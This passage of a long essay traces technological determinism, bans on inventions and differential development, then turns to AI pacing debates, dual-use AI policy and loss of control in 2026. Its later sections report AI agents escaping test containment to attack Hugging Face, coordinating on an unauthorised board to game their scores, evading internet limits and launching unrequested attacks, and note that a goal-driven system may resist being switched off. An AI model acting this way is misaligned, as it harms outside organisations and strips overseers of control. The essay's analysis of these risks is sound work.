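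The best evidence that a technology is hard to stop is how easy inventors are to replace. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and his rival Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. In his "technology completion conjecture", which *Differential Technology Development* discusses, Bostrom makes the bolder claim that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could give them.

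"Eventually" can be a long time, though. Charles Babbage began designing mechanical calculating engines in the 1820s, and the Science Museum in London finished building one to his plans in 1991. Sandberg gives the semaphore telegraph as another idea that people could have used long before they did. So even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't determine when inventions arrive or in what order, and the danger depends on both.

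### Ellul and the most efficient method

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave determinism its most uncompromising form in a 1954 book, published in English as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean every rationally developed method, in any field, that is the most efficient available. The term covered machines, but also office routines, advertising and the training of athletes.

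Ellul argued that once people can measure the results of different methods, they no longer really choose between them, just as nobody chooses whether four is greater than three. Someone who sticks to a less efficient method loses to someone who does not. In his account, technique then grows through countless small improvements by forgotten people, and each improvement creates problems that only more technique can solve. He also thought nobody could keep the good techniques and drop the bad ones, because they depend on one another. He concluded that "technique has become autonomous", a line Feenberg quotes in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*. In the 1964 English edition, he added a French politician's remark that since the atomic bomb was possible, it was necessary.

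Ellul did not think all this was fated. In the foreword to the same edition, he named three things that might change the course of events: a general war, an intervention by God, and a large number of people becoming aware of what was happening to them.

The comparison with numbers is the weak point. Four is greater than three whatever anybody wants, but a method is efficient only for some purpose, and people can change the purpose. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg gives the example of American steamboats, whose boilers killed or injured more than 5,000 people between 1816 and 1852. Owners resisted stronger boilers because they cost more. Congress then changed what counted as a good boiler by imposing safety rules. Engineers built to those rules, and today nobody would call a boiler inefficient for being safe.

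Feenberg accepts Ellul's view that tools are not neutral and that they shape how people live, but he rejects the idea that technology has one fixed essence and therefore one possible future. He reports that scholars have largely abandoned determinism, which swept the humanities after the Second World War, but he does not think their case studies have refuted it. He writes that if Japanese and Americans end up differing only over sushi and hamburgers, cultural difference has ceased to matter. He therefore looks for differences in the design of the machines themselves.

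The boilers are a good example of that, but Congress had no rival in governing the river trade. A government that fears attack has less freedom to decide what counts as efficient, because a fighter aircraft that loses is a bad fighter, whatever else its builders cared about. Ellul's argument depends mostly on rivalry, and it is much weaker where rivals are few or can reach an agreement.

Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) borrows much from Ellul but makes a more modest claim. Winner thought that people are still formally in charge but drift. They build large systems without deciding what kind of life they want, then adjust their aims to suit the systems they have. He called this adjustment reverse adaptation. An organisation with expensive equipment and a trained workforce looks for a mission that will use them, as NASA had to after the Moon landings. It may also promote the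 needs it serves, or find a crisis that justifies its growth.

Winner read Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* in the same spirit, arguing that Victor Frankenstein's real failure is that he runs away from the creature and takes no responsibility for it. Winner suggested that people should sometimes disconnect a technology on purpose to find out how much they depend on it. A town could try this with cars for a month, but it is hardest to do with the machines that matter most here, such as missile warning systems.

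### Thompson, Williams and the arms race

In December 1979 the NATO countries decided to put new American cruise and Pershing missiles in Western Europe, in response to new Soviet missiles. The English historian E. P. Thompson, who became a leader of the movement against both sides' missiles, published "Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization" in *New Left Review* in 1980. Marx had written that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill gives you one with an industrial capitalist. Thompson asked what kind of society the nuclear weapons industry gives you.

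Thompson used the word exterminism for those features of a society's economy, politics and ideology that push it towards the extermination of multitudes. Each superpower had laboratories, arms factories and security services whose work depended on having an enemy. Whatever one side developed gave the other side's weapons makers a reason for their next project, so the two systems sustained each other and came to resemble each other. War could come without anyone wanting it. Thompson thought the last step might be an accident, but it would follow from decades of preparation, and the motives of the guilty party would explain little.

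The critic Raymond Williams replied in the same journal a few months later. He shared Thompson's politics but thought the essay came close to technological determinism. He argued that weapons systems exist because particular people ask for them, design them, vote to fund them and decide where to put them, usually knowing what they are doing. Williams also worried that readers who believed an impersonal force was carrying them towards extermination would have little reason to join a campaign.

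MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) supports Williams with evidence from 140 interviews about nuclear missile guidance. Missiles became more accurate where somebody wanted them to, not simply because guidance technology improves. The US Navy long thought of its submarine missiles as weapons against cities, for which moderate accuracy was enough, while the Air Force wanted to hit Soviet missile silos. Makers of similar guidance systems for airliners reached adequate accuracy and then worked on cost and reliability instead.

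Later events also favour Williams's view. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished the missiles Thompson had been campaigning against, on both sides. The treaty lapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it and withdrew, so the pressure Thompson described had not gone away. He was right that each government's choices narrow the other's, but the treaty shows that both still have some choice and can widen it by acting together.

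### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why people who can steer a technology usually do not know where to steer it. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. Later the effects are plain, but by then so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

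Leaded petrol is an example. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and the new fuel went on sale in 1923. It was then one product of a few companies, and there were other ways to prevent knocking. In October 1924 five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and several cities banned the fuel. The US Surgeon General called a conference, and sales stopped while a committee studied a few hundred drivers and garage workers. After some months the committee found no good grounds for prohibition and advised further research. The industry paid for most of that research over the next forty years.

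In 1926, giving up leaded fuel would have required only a few companies to drop one product. By 1970, refineries and car engines all over the world were designed for it. The United States began to reduce lead in fuel in the 1970s but banned it in ordinary road fuel only from 1996. The last country to stop selling leaded fuel for cars was Algeria, in 2021.

However, the case does not quite fit the first half of the dilemma, because people had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. At the conference, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that it would poison the public too gradually for anyone to notice. The committee had a warning but no proof, and it put the burden of proof on those who wanted to stop. Some apparent ignorance about new technology is therefore the result of a decision about who must prove their case. Midgley's other famous invention, the chemicals he helped to develop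 around 1930 that later damaged the ozone layer, fits the dilemma better. Nobody could have foreseen that damage, because scientists worked out the chemistry only in 1974.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can notice soon and correct cheaply, and keeping alternatives available. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His advice is good for petrol but, like Ogburn's picture of law catching up with factory accidents, it applies only if somebody survives the mistake to correct it.

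### Has mankind ever gone back on an invention?

Stanley Baldwin, whose prediction about the bombing of Europe proved badly wrong, told the House of Commons on 10 November 1932 that "We have never known mankind to go back on a new invention." Baldwin (1932), in *A Fear for the Future*, considered ways of controlling air warfare and rejected nearly all of them. He argued that if governments limited the size of aircraft, scientists would turn to making a bomb the size of a walnut. If they prohibited bombing, a desperate country would bomb anyway. If they abolished air forces, airliners could still carry bombs. He hoped that governments might find a way to control civil aviation, but expected any investigation to take a long time.

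Baldwin then told the young men of Europe that the decision was theirs and they should not blame the old men when the bombs fell. The Spectator (1932) answered that the responsibility belonged to Baldwin and his colleagues. This was fair, because he led the largest party in a government that had just defeated the opposition's motion by 402 votes to 44, according to Airminded, a website on the history of air power. It is worth checking whether a minister who says that nobody can go back on an invention has tried to do so.

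Baldwin also contradicted himself. A few minutes after his famous sentence, he said that some instruments were so terrible that mankind had resolved not to use them, and that he knew of at least three inventions proposed in the last war but never used.

His sentence sounds stronger than it is because "going back" can mean several things. People may stop using a weapon but keep stocks of it. Britain and Germany both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War and did not use it against each other on the battlefield, mostly from fear of retaliation. Their restraint is an exception to Baldwin's rule that war breaks down all conventions, though Italy had used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China. People may also stop making a weapon and destroy their stocks, as the United States did with biological weapons after 1969. Losing the ability to make a weapon looks impossible, and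 Anders and Forge both treated such knowledge as permanent.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) partly rejects the claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. Explicit knowledge, which people can write down, will survive in libraries. But much skill is tacit, which means that people cannot put all of it into words and have to learn it from somebody or by trial and error. Few people, for example, can explain how they ride a bicycle. If a generation of designers retires without training successors, their tacit knowledge will be lost.

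MacKenzie sets out their three kinds of evidence at length in *Knowing Machines*. The history of the first bomb shows that eminent physicists badly misjudged how far theory would take them. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced men and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the Los Alamos laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

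The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then, computer programs of up to a million lines did much of the designers' calculating, but the designers insisted that the programs did not replace judgement. One said that the programs accounted for 95 per cent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. In their 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers and that the number was falling fast.

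The third kind of evidence is how slowly the bomb spread, even to countries that had the plans. A spy at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet physicists were excellent, Stalin gave them everything they asked for, and they set out to copy the design. They still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the bomb, although they spent part of that time producing plutonium in a country ruined by the war. The British also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

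A loss like the one MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted has since happened on a small scale. When the United States began to refurbish one of its submarine warheads around 2000, it needed a material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The factory was gone, the records were sparse and most of the people who knew the process had left. Relearning it delayed the work by about a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. Engineers eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity whose importance the original makers had not recognized.

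But they did relearn it within a few years, and one should expect an effect of roughly that size. MacKenzie and Spinardi caution that people now know a bomb is possible, which the first designers did not, and that they could borrow skills from nuclear power and the non-nuclear arms industry. Someone content with a crude device might also find a shorter way. The sociologists compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without stopping them. They think that after about two generations without any design work, a government that wanted the bomb again would face a task more like inventing than copying, and that inspectors and intelligence agencies might well notice the effort in time. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, builds on this and describes disarmament as unmaking a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, with the loss of tacit knowledge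 as one part.

Baldwin's claim is therefore wrong about use and manufacture, and only mostly right about knowledge. How reassuring this is depends on the technology. A trained AI model, for example, is a computer file, and someone who steals a copy can run it without any of the skill needed to make it.

### Giving up a line of research

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted people to give up some technologies before they had them. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he named genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Building an atomic bomb had taken rare materials and a large state project, but Joy thought these three technologies would require mostly knowledge, and that their products might be able to copy themselves. He thought the only realistic course was to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge,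 which he called relinquishment.

To carry this out, Joy relied on governments to verify that nobody was cheating, and on scientists and engineers to take something like a doctor's oath and refuse to work on the most dangerous technologies. He took encouragement from the American decision to give up biological weapons and the 1972 treaty that followed. This was a poor example, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them scientists, and few refused to take part.

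A quarter of a century later, nobody has relinquished any of Joy's three fields. But he asked for an unusually broad ban, and narrower ones have sometimes worked. Sandberg reviews many attempts. Canada banned margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, mainly to please dairy farmers. The American government failed to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code. By contrast, a 1995 protocol prohibited lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them in battle, and interest in such weapons has stayed low. Human reproductive cloning is illegal in many countries, and hardly anyone wants it. Sandberg doubts two often-cited examples of successful bans, imperial China's on overseas trade and the Ottoman Empire's on printing, because historians disagree about how far either was real.

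He finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply out of sight, when the rewards are great, and when many parties have to agree. None of the bans he lists was completely effective. He adds that stopping research is easier than stopping use, because most researchers work openly and need funding, whereas a drug dealer, for example, is already breaking the law.

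By these standards the most advanced AI is a mixed case. Training it takes enormous, highly visible data centres, which makes it easier to control. But the rewards are very great, and several companies in at least two rival countries are pursuing them. Both of these facts make control harder. The equipment needed to match any given level of ability also tends to get cheaper, so training may not stay so visible.

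### Getting the defence first

Differential technology development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. It is less demanding than relinquishment. Bostrom proposed it in a 2002 paper on existential risks. Sandberg suggests that the followers of the philosopher Mo Zi may have tried something similar in China more than two thousand years ago, when they developed defensive engineering and offered it to threatened cities, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical.

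The reasoning is that the risk depends on how long a dangerous technology exists before there is protection against it. Suppose the technology will arrive in 10 years and the protection in 25, with a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year in between. The chance of disaster over those 15 years is about 26 per cent. If people delay the technology by five years and get the protection five years sooner, the gap shrinks to 5 years and the chance to about 10 per cent. If they delay both by five years, the gap is still 15 years, and they gain only five more years before the danger arrives.

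Sandberg distinguishes between technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, such as carbon capture at a power station, defences against it, and substitutes that make it unnecessary. He also imagines technologies arriving in a different order. There was no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, the epidemics that killed so many people in the Americas could have been avoided.

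This policy's great advantage over Joy's proposal is that it assumes much less about who can steer technology. It requires no world authority or ban. A single foundation or ministry can make a difference by paying for better vaccines or air filters, even if everyone else carries on as before.

But it assumes that funders can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, and Collingridge's dilemma applies to defences too. A government with a missile shield might feel free to attack. Researchers developed the method of training AI models on human ratings of their answers partly as safety work, and it then helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Changing the order in which technologies are developed may not prevent every danger either. Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic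 damage. He thinks a few may be "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against in any order. The only protection against those would be relinquishment, which here means not looking for them.

### Pacing AI in 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies asked for a way to slow their own work. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatories, warns of a real risk that AI which automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the results. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing such work. The signatories want governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, though they do not ask anyone to do so yet. Each company and each country is now under strong pressure not to slow down alone, which is why they want that option.

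Thompson would have recognised this situation, in which rivals drive one another towards something that many of those involved fear. Williams might have pointed out that the identifiable people here had signed their names, including Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, two of the founders of OpenAI. But so many of them felt unable to act without a government, which suggests that people can be identifiable without being in control.

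Some companies did slow down for a while. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, and in September it announced a wider pause. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the summer to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. A yellow flag works because race officials can punish drivers who ignore it, but the companies, as Siegler noted, had no formal agreement.

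In September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing AI progress enough for safety to keep up. The American government was unwilling, and President Trump vowed that month never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. China was also cool to the idea, calling it a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026).

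On 30 November Amodei published a second part, with five principles for a federal law. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the same access employees have. The law would also set a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors and provide for pacing the frontier in general. The speed limit is meant to ensure that "humans stay in the loop of AI development", according to a post by Amodei reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

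Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that no incident had caused the delay and that smaller research projects would continue. The company had already moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and was moving more than a hundred others. These moves matter more than the delay because they slow capability work and speed up safety work, which narrows the gap between the two. A delay that also stopped safety work would leave that gap unchanged.

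OpenAI's leaders answered within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that the company has since suggested a measure of progress that could help with pacing, and has agreed to admit some outside evaluators. The same round-up describes a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the latest at the frontier. In early December 2026, then, OpenAI had just released a model while another leading company was delaying its next one, and the law that would bind them both was still a proposal.

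Amodei believes that Congress can steer AI development and that American companies can withstand it. He still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, quotes this and disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to reach an agreement with China. If that failed, he thinks it should resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

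ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that slowing down would shorten the American lead less than people expect. It puts the Chinese companies six or seven months behind, but estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. They learn from American models and methods, so if the American companies slowed down, the Chinese companies would lose some of that help.

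If these estimates are roughly right, Congress could impose a delay of some months without China's agreement. But even 14 months is far less than the many years that Lifland thinks necessary. Who has to steer AI therefore depends on how long it takes to make it safe. A few companies and one legislature may be enough if it takes months, but a decade would require the kind of international authority that the Franck committee wanted in 1945. Amodei and Lifland disagree about this unsettled technical question at least as much as about politics.

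Talk of inevitability can also affect what happens. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three influential groups of writers on AI: those who fear extinction, those who want to accelerate progress, and critics of its present harms. They conclude that all three treat the technology's path as more or less fixed, which narrows the policies people consider. However, the comparison rests on one text from each group. The text from those who fear extinction calls for an "off switch" and the critics' text says that people can refuse harmful systems, neither of which would make sense if the path were fixed.

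The point applies better to the companies. When Amodei dismissed any substantial slowing in January, he was partly predicting his own behaviour, and before the end of the year his company, Anthropic, had put off a major training run. Slowing down may become harder, however. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, so it now has many more owners who may want the next model soon. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress on security by January.

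## Artificial intelligence: dual use, and systems that act

A company that slows down to work on safety has to guard against two dangers: misuse, in which somebody uses an AI system to do harm, and loss of control, in which the system does harm that nobody directed. Governments and companies have based most of their precautions on the idea of dual use, which suits misuse quite well but is much less help with loss of control. Small cases of loss of control began to happen in 2026.

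### From toxic molecules to a legal definition

In 2021 the organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference asked an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how people might misuse AI in drug discovery. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at the company used software to look for new medicines and avoid poisons. When they had it look for poisons instead, it proposed 40,000 molecules within hours, including a known nerve agent and others that it predicted would be more toxic. Nobody made any of them. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the researchers said they had never thought about misuse before.

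This is a nearly pure case of dual use, since a program that can recognise poisons well enough to avoid them can also be set to seek them. It is weaker evidence of new danger. In the reply *A different shade of grey* (2022), Chris von Csefalvay called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable, given how many already exist. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995 with sarin, which chemists had known since the 1930s. A longer list of poisons would not have helped the cult with the trouble it had making and spreading the sarin.

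President Joe Biden made dual use a legal category for AI in an order of October 2023. The text in the Federal Register (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples of what such a model might do:

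- make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enable powerful cyber attacks by finding and exploiting flaws in software automatically;
- permit the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Companies had to tell the government what they planned for such models, how they protected them from theft and how the models performed in safety tests. Until officials settled on a better threshold, the duty applied to any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

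The first two examples rightly concern ease and harm. The third hardly describes a use. It could refer to a person who uses a model to escape supervision, but it also covers a model that deceives its supervisors, which requires no ill-intentioned user. The drafters evidently had both misuse and loss of control in mind, and put them under a term that fits only misuse.

### A threshold that the public cannot see

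Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and signed a new one on 2 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the new order replaces the old category with the "covered frontier model", and a classified test of cyber capability will determine which models qualify. Developers may volunteer to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the order expressly does not authorise licensing.

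The new category no longer uses the term "dual-use", but it keeps the idea. The Congressional Research Service compares the approach to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. The category is narrower than Biden's because only cyber capability counts towards it. The Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. Concern about control remains mainly in a memorandum that Trump issued three days later, which requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "steerable, and controllable".

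Merve Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, and that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress. She acknowledges that a published test would show adversaries what the government can and cannot detect. This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but a weaker one for hiding roughly how dangerous a model has to be, given that export control lists are public. The government was also slow to publish the voluntary framework, which was not secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that officials had finalised it in August but not released it.

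### One model in several versions

AI companies have developed their own way of handling dual use, which is to restrict some versions of a model more than others. Anthropic issues one underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1 and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ in their safeguards. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests and running separate software that blocks them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level on the company's own scale. Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the full capability. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

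Two such versions would have counted as the same dual-use model under Biden's order, because its definition disregarded the safeguards that the companies' approach depends on.

In April 2026 the first Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the main operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic used staged access, giving the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. By June the number of organisations with access was growing from roughly 50 to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). This is an example of differential technology development, which suits software better than biology because a repair, once installed, permanently stops that particular attack.

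Giving more organisations access to the model brings in more defenders, but it also creates more places where a thief or a disloyal employee could get at it. If each organisation had a one in a thousand chance each year of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be about 5 per cent with 50 organisations and 18 per cent with 200. The company can limit the damage by having its partners use the model over the internet instead of giving them copies, because it can then cut off their access.

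Trump's order also lets officials help choose the partners but, as Mondaq notes, gives no criteria for choosing them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use such a role against companies they were in dispute with. He had some grounds for this warning, since the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain and Anthropic had sued.

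All of these arrangements treat the user as the source of danger. The company asks who its customers are and what they want, and gives the more dangerous version to those it trusts. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, state this assumption explicitly when they write that AI systems are "agents only by projection", meaning that people attribute their own intentions to the machine. They want regulators to treat research on powerful language models like dangerous research in biology, and they rewrite the American biosecurity board's seven categories for this purpose. But their list includes unpredictable behaviour that engineers have no robust way to control, which is dangerous even when every user means well.

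### What novices managed in a laboratory

If users are the danger, it matters how much a model adds to what they could do without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far on this question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 sessions of four hours. They had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease.

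Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the software that normally blocks dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily have arisen by chance.

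The trial had too few successes to show whether AI made a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and they ended up with only about a one in three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. Their result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group tended to do better on other measures. About 69 per cent of them grew human cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, though the plausible range included no effect.

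The trial also bears on the argument that tacit skill protects the world from dangerous knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after seeing someone do it. But growing cells without a teacher was less difficult than experts had expected. Participants struggled more with assembling DNA, where the models often gave them wrong answers. Wrong answers are a failure of explicit knowledge, so this obstacle may shrink as models improve.

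A real attacker would have to do several things that the trial left out, such as setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, but could take longer than eight weeks and might not be a beginner. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A trial with undergraduates can neither confirm nor refute that assessment. No trial of this kind seems to have been published for the models of 2026, and the best models of mid-2025 are now far behind them.

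The case for restricting access is therefore stronger for cyber attacks than for biology, at least where beginners are concerned. A model can carry out the computer work itself, but someone it advises in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand.

### Wiener on purpose and speed

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried about machines that act. In an article for *Science*, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", he rejected the common reassurance that people always stay in control of a machine because it can do only what they put into it. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play draughts and could beat him after some hours of practice.

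Wiener thought people might understand what such a machine was doing only after it had finished. They could in principle criticise its decisions, but the criticism would come too late to matter.

He combined this with an old folk-tale theme. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in an accident at work. Wiener feared that a learning machine would grant wishes in the same way. If generals trained one on war games, it would aim at whatever counted as victory in the game, and it might win on points even if the country was destroyed. He therefore argued that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

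Wiener's argument depends on a machine being fast and also having the wrong purpose. Speed is useful in a machine with the right purpose, and people can stop a slow machine with the wrong purpose and try again. The argument is strongest when the result is irreversible.

Samuel published a reply in *Science* a few months later. He wrote that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either its programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that machines resent their makers, but Wiener's argument did not depend on that idea. His concern arises with the subsidiary intentions, because a programmer who approves of the goal may be appalled by the means. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains the modern version of this point. Whatever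 a system's final goal is, it will probably do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so it may pursue both without being asked.

Samuel's reply is also less true of modern AI in one respect. He wrote the rules by which his program learned and could follow how they worked. Engineers make a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing the rules it follows, and they often cannot explain why it does what it does.

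### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models and data. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.) OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack and believed it had isolated them from the outside world and from one another. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it.

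METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were trying mainly to find out how the test would score them, and less to steal the answers.

No user misused the system in this case. OpenAI did not intend to harm Hugging Face, and checking customers more carefully would not have helped, because no customers were involved. The case also resembles what Wiener described. The testers wanted to know how well the agents could hack, and used a score as a proxy. The agents pursued the score in ways the testers had not intended, and the attack ended a week before the company knew whose it was.

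A sceptic can reasonably call this an ordinary security failure. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking exercise, and they did roughly what it had asked, but to the wrong target. Somebody should have built a better enclosure, just as somebody should have maintained the air filters in Sverdlovsk. The comparison holds for blame, since people chose to run the test and are responsible for how they ran it, but it is less helpful for deciding what to build next time. Unlike anthrax spores, a capable agent with a reason to get out may look for a hole, trying one route after another, possibly with help from hundreds of copies.

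The case was not unique. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly, and it reported a fourth incident in September. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got round the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. This incident did little harm, but the company had already had every reason to check its limits two months earlier.

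Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute have tested the tendency more systematically. The Next Web reported in September that they ran an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with its cyber safeguards off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, it carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. These were simulated systems, and the rates might be quite different in ordinary work. But the finding is awkward for staged access, which gives the most trustworthy users the version with the fewest safeguards. If a model may launch attacks without being asked, that version is the most likely to do so.

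None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. Nobody is known to have died, and there is no sign that the agents at Hugging Face had any aim beyond the test.

### What losing control means

Whether OpenAI lost control in July depends on what control means. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, survey existing definitions and find that most describe people failing to constrain an AI system but leave control itself undefined. Some definitions include an AI system actively undermining its supervisors. Others describe people gradually losing influence over the economy, culture and the state, with no single moment at which a machine takes over.

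In Chin and colleagues' own definition, someone is in control if they can choose goals that are attainable but not certain to come about anyway, and can reliably achieve them. They think this requires four things. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. The parts of the system they rely on must have goals that fit well enough with theirs.

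By this standard OpenAI had no difficulty setting goals, but it fell short to some degree on the other three requirements. The company did not notice the attack while it was happening, so it could not intervene. Its barriers did not cover what the agents tried, and the agents' pursuit of a score conflicted with the purpose of the test. The company still had control at a higher level, since it could stop the agents, change its methods and halt training, and it later did. Chin and his colleagues allow for this by treating control as a matter of degree that depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level.

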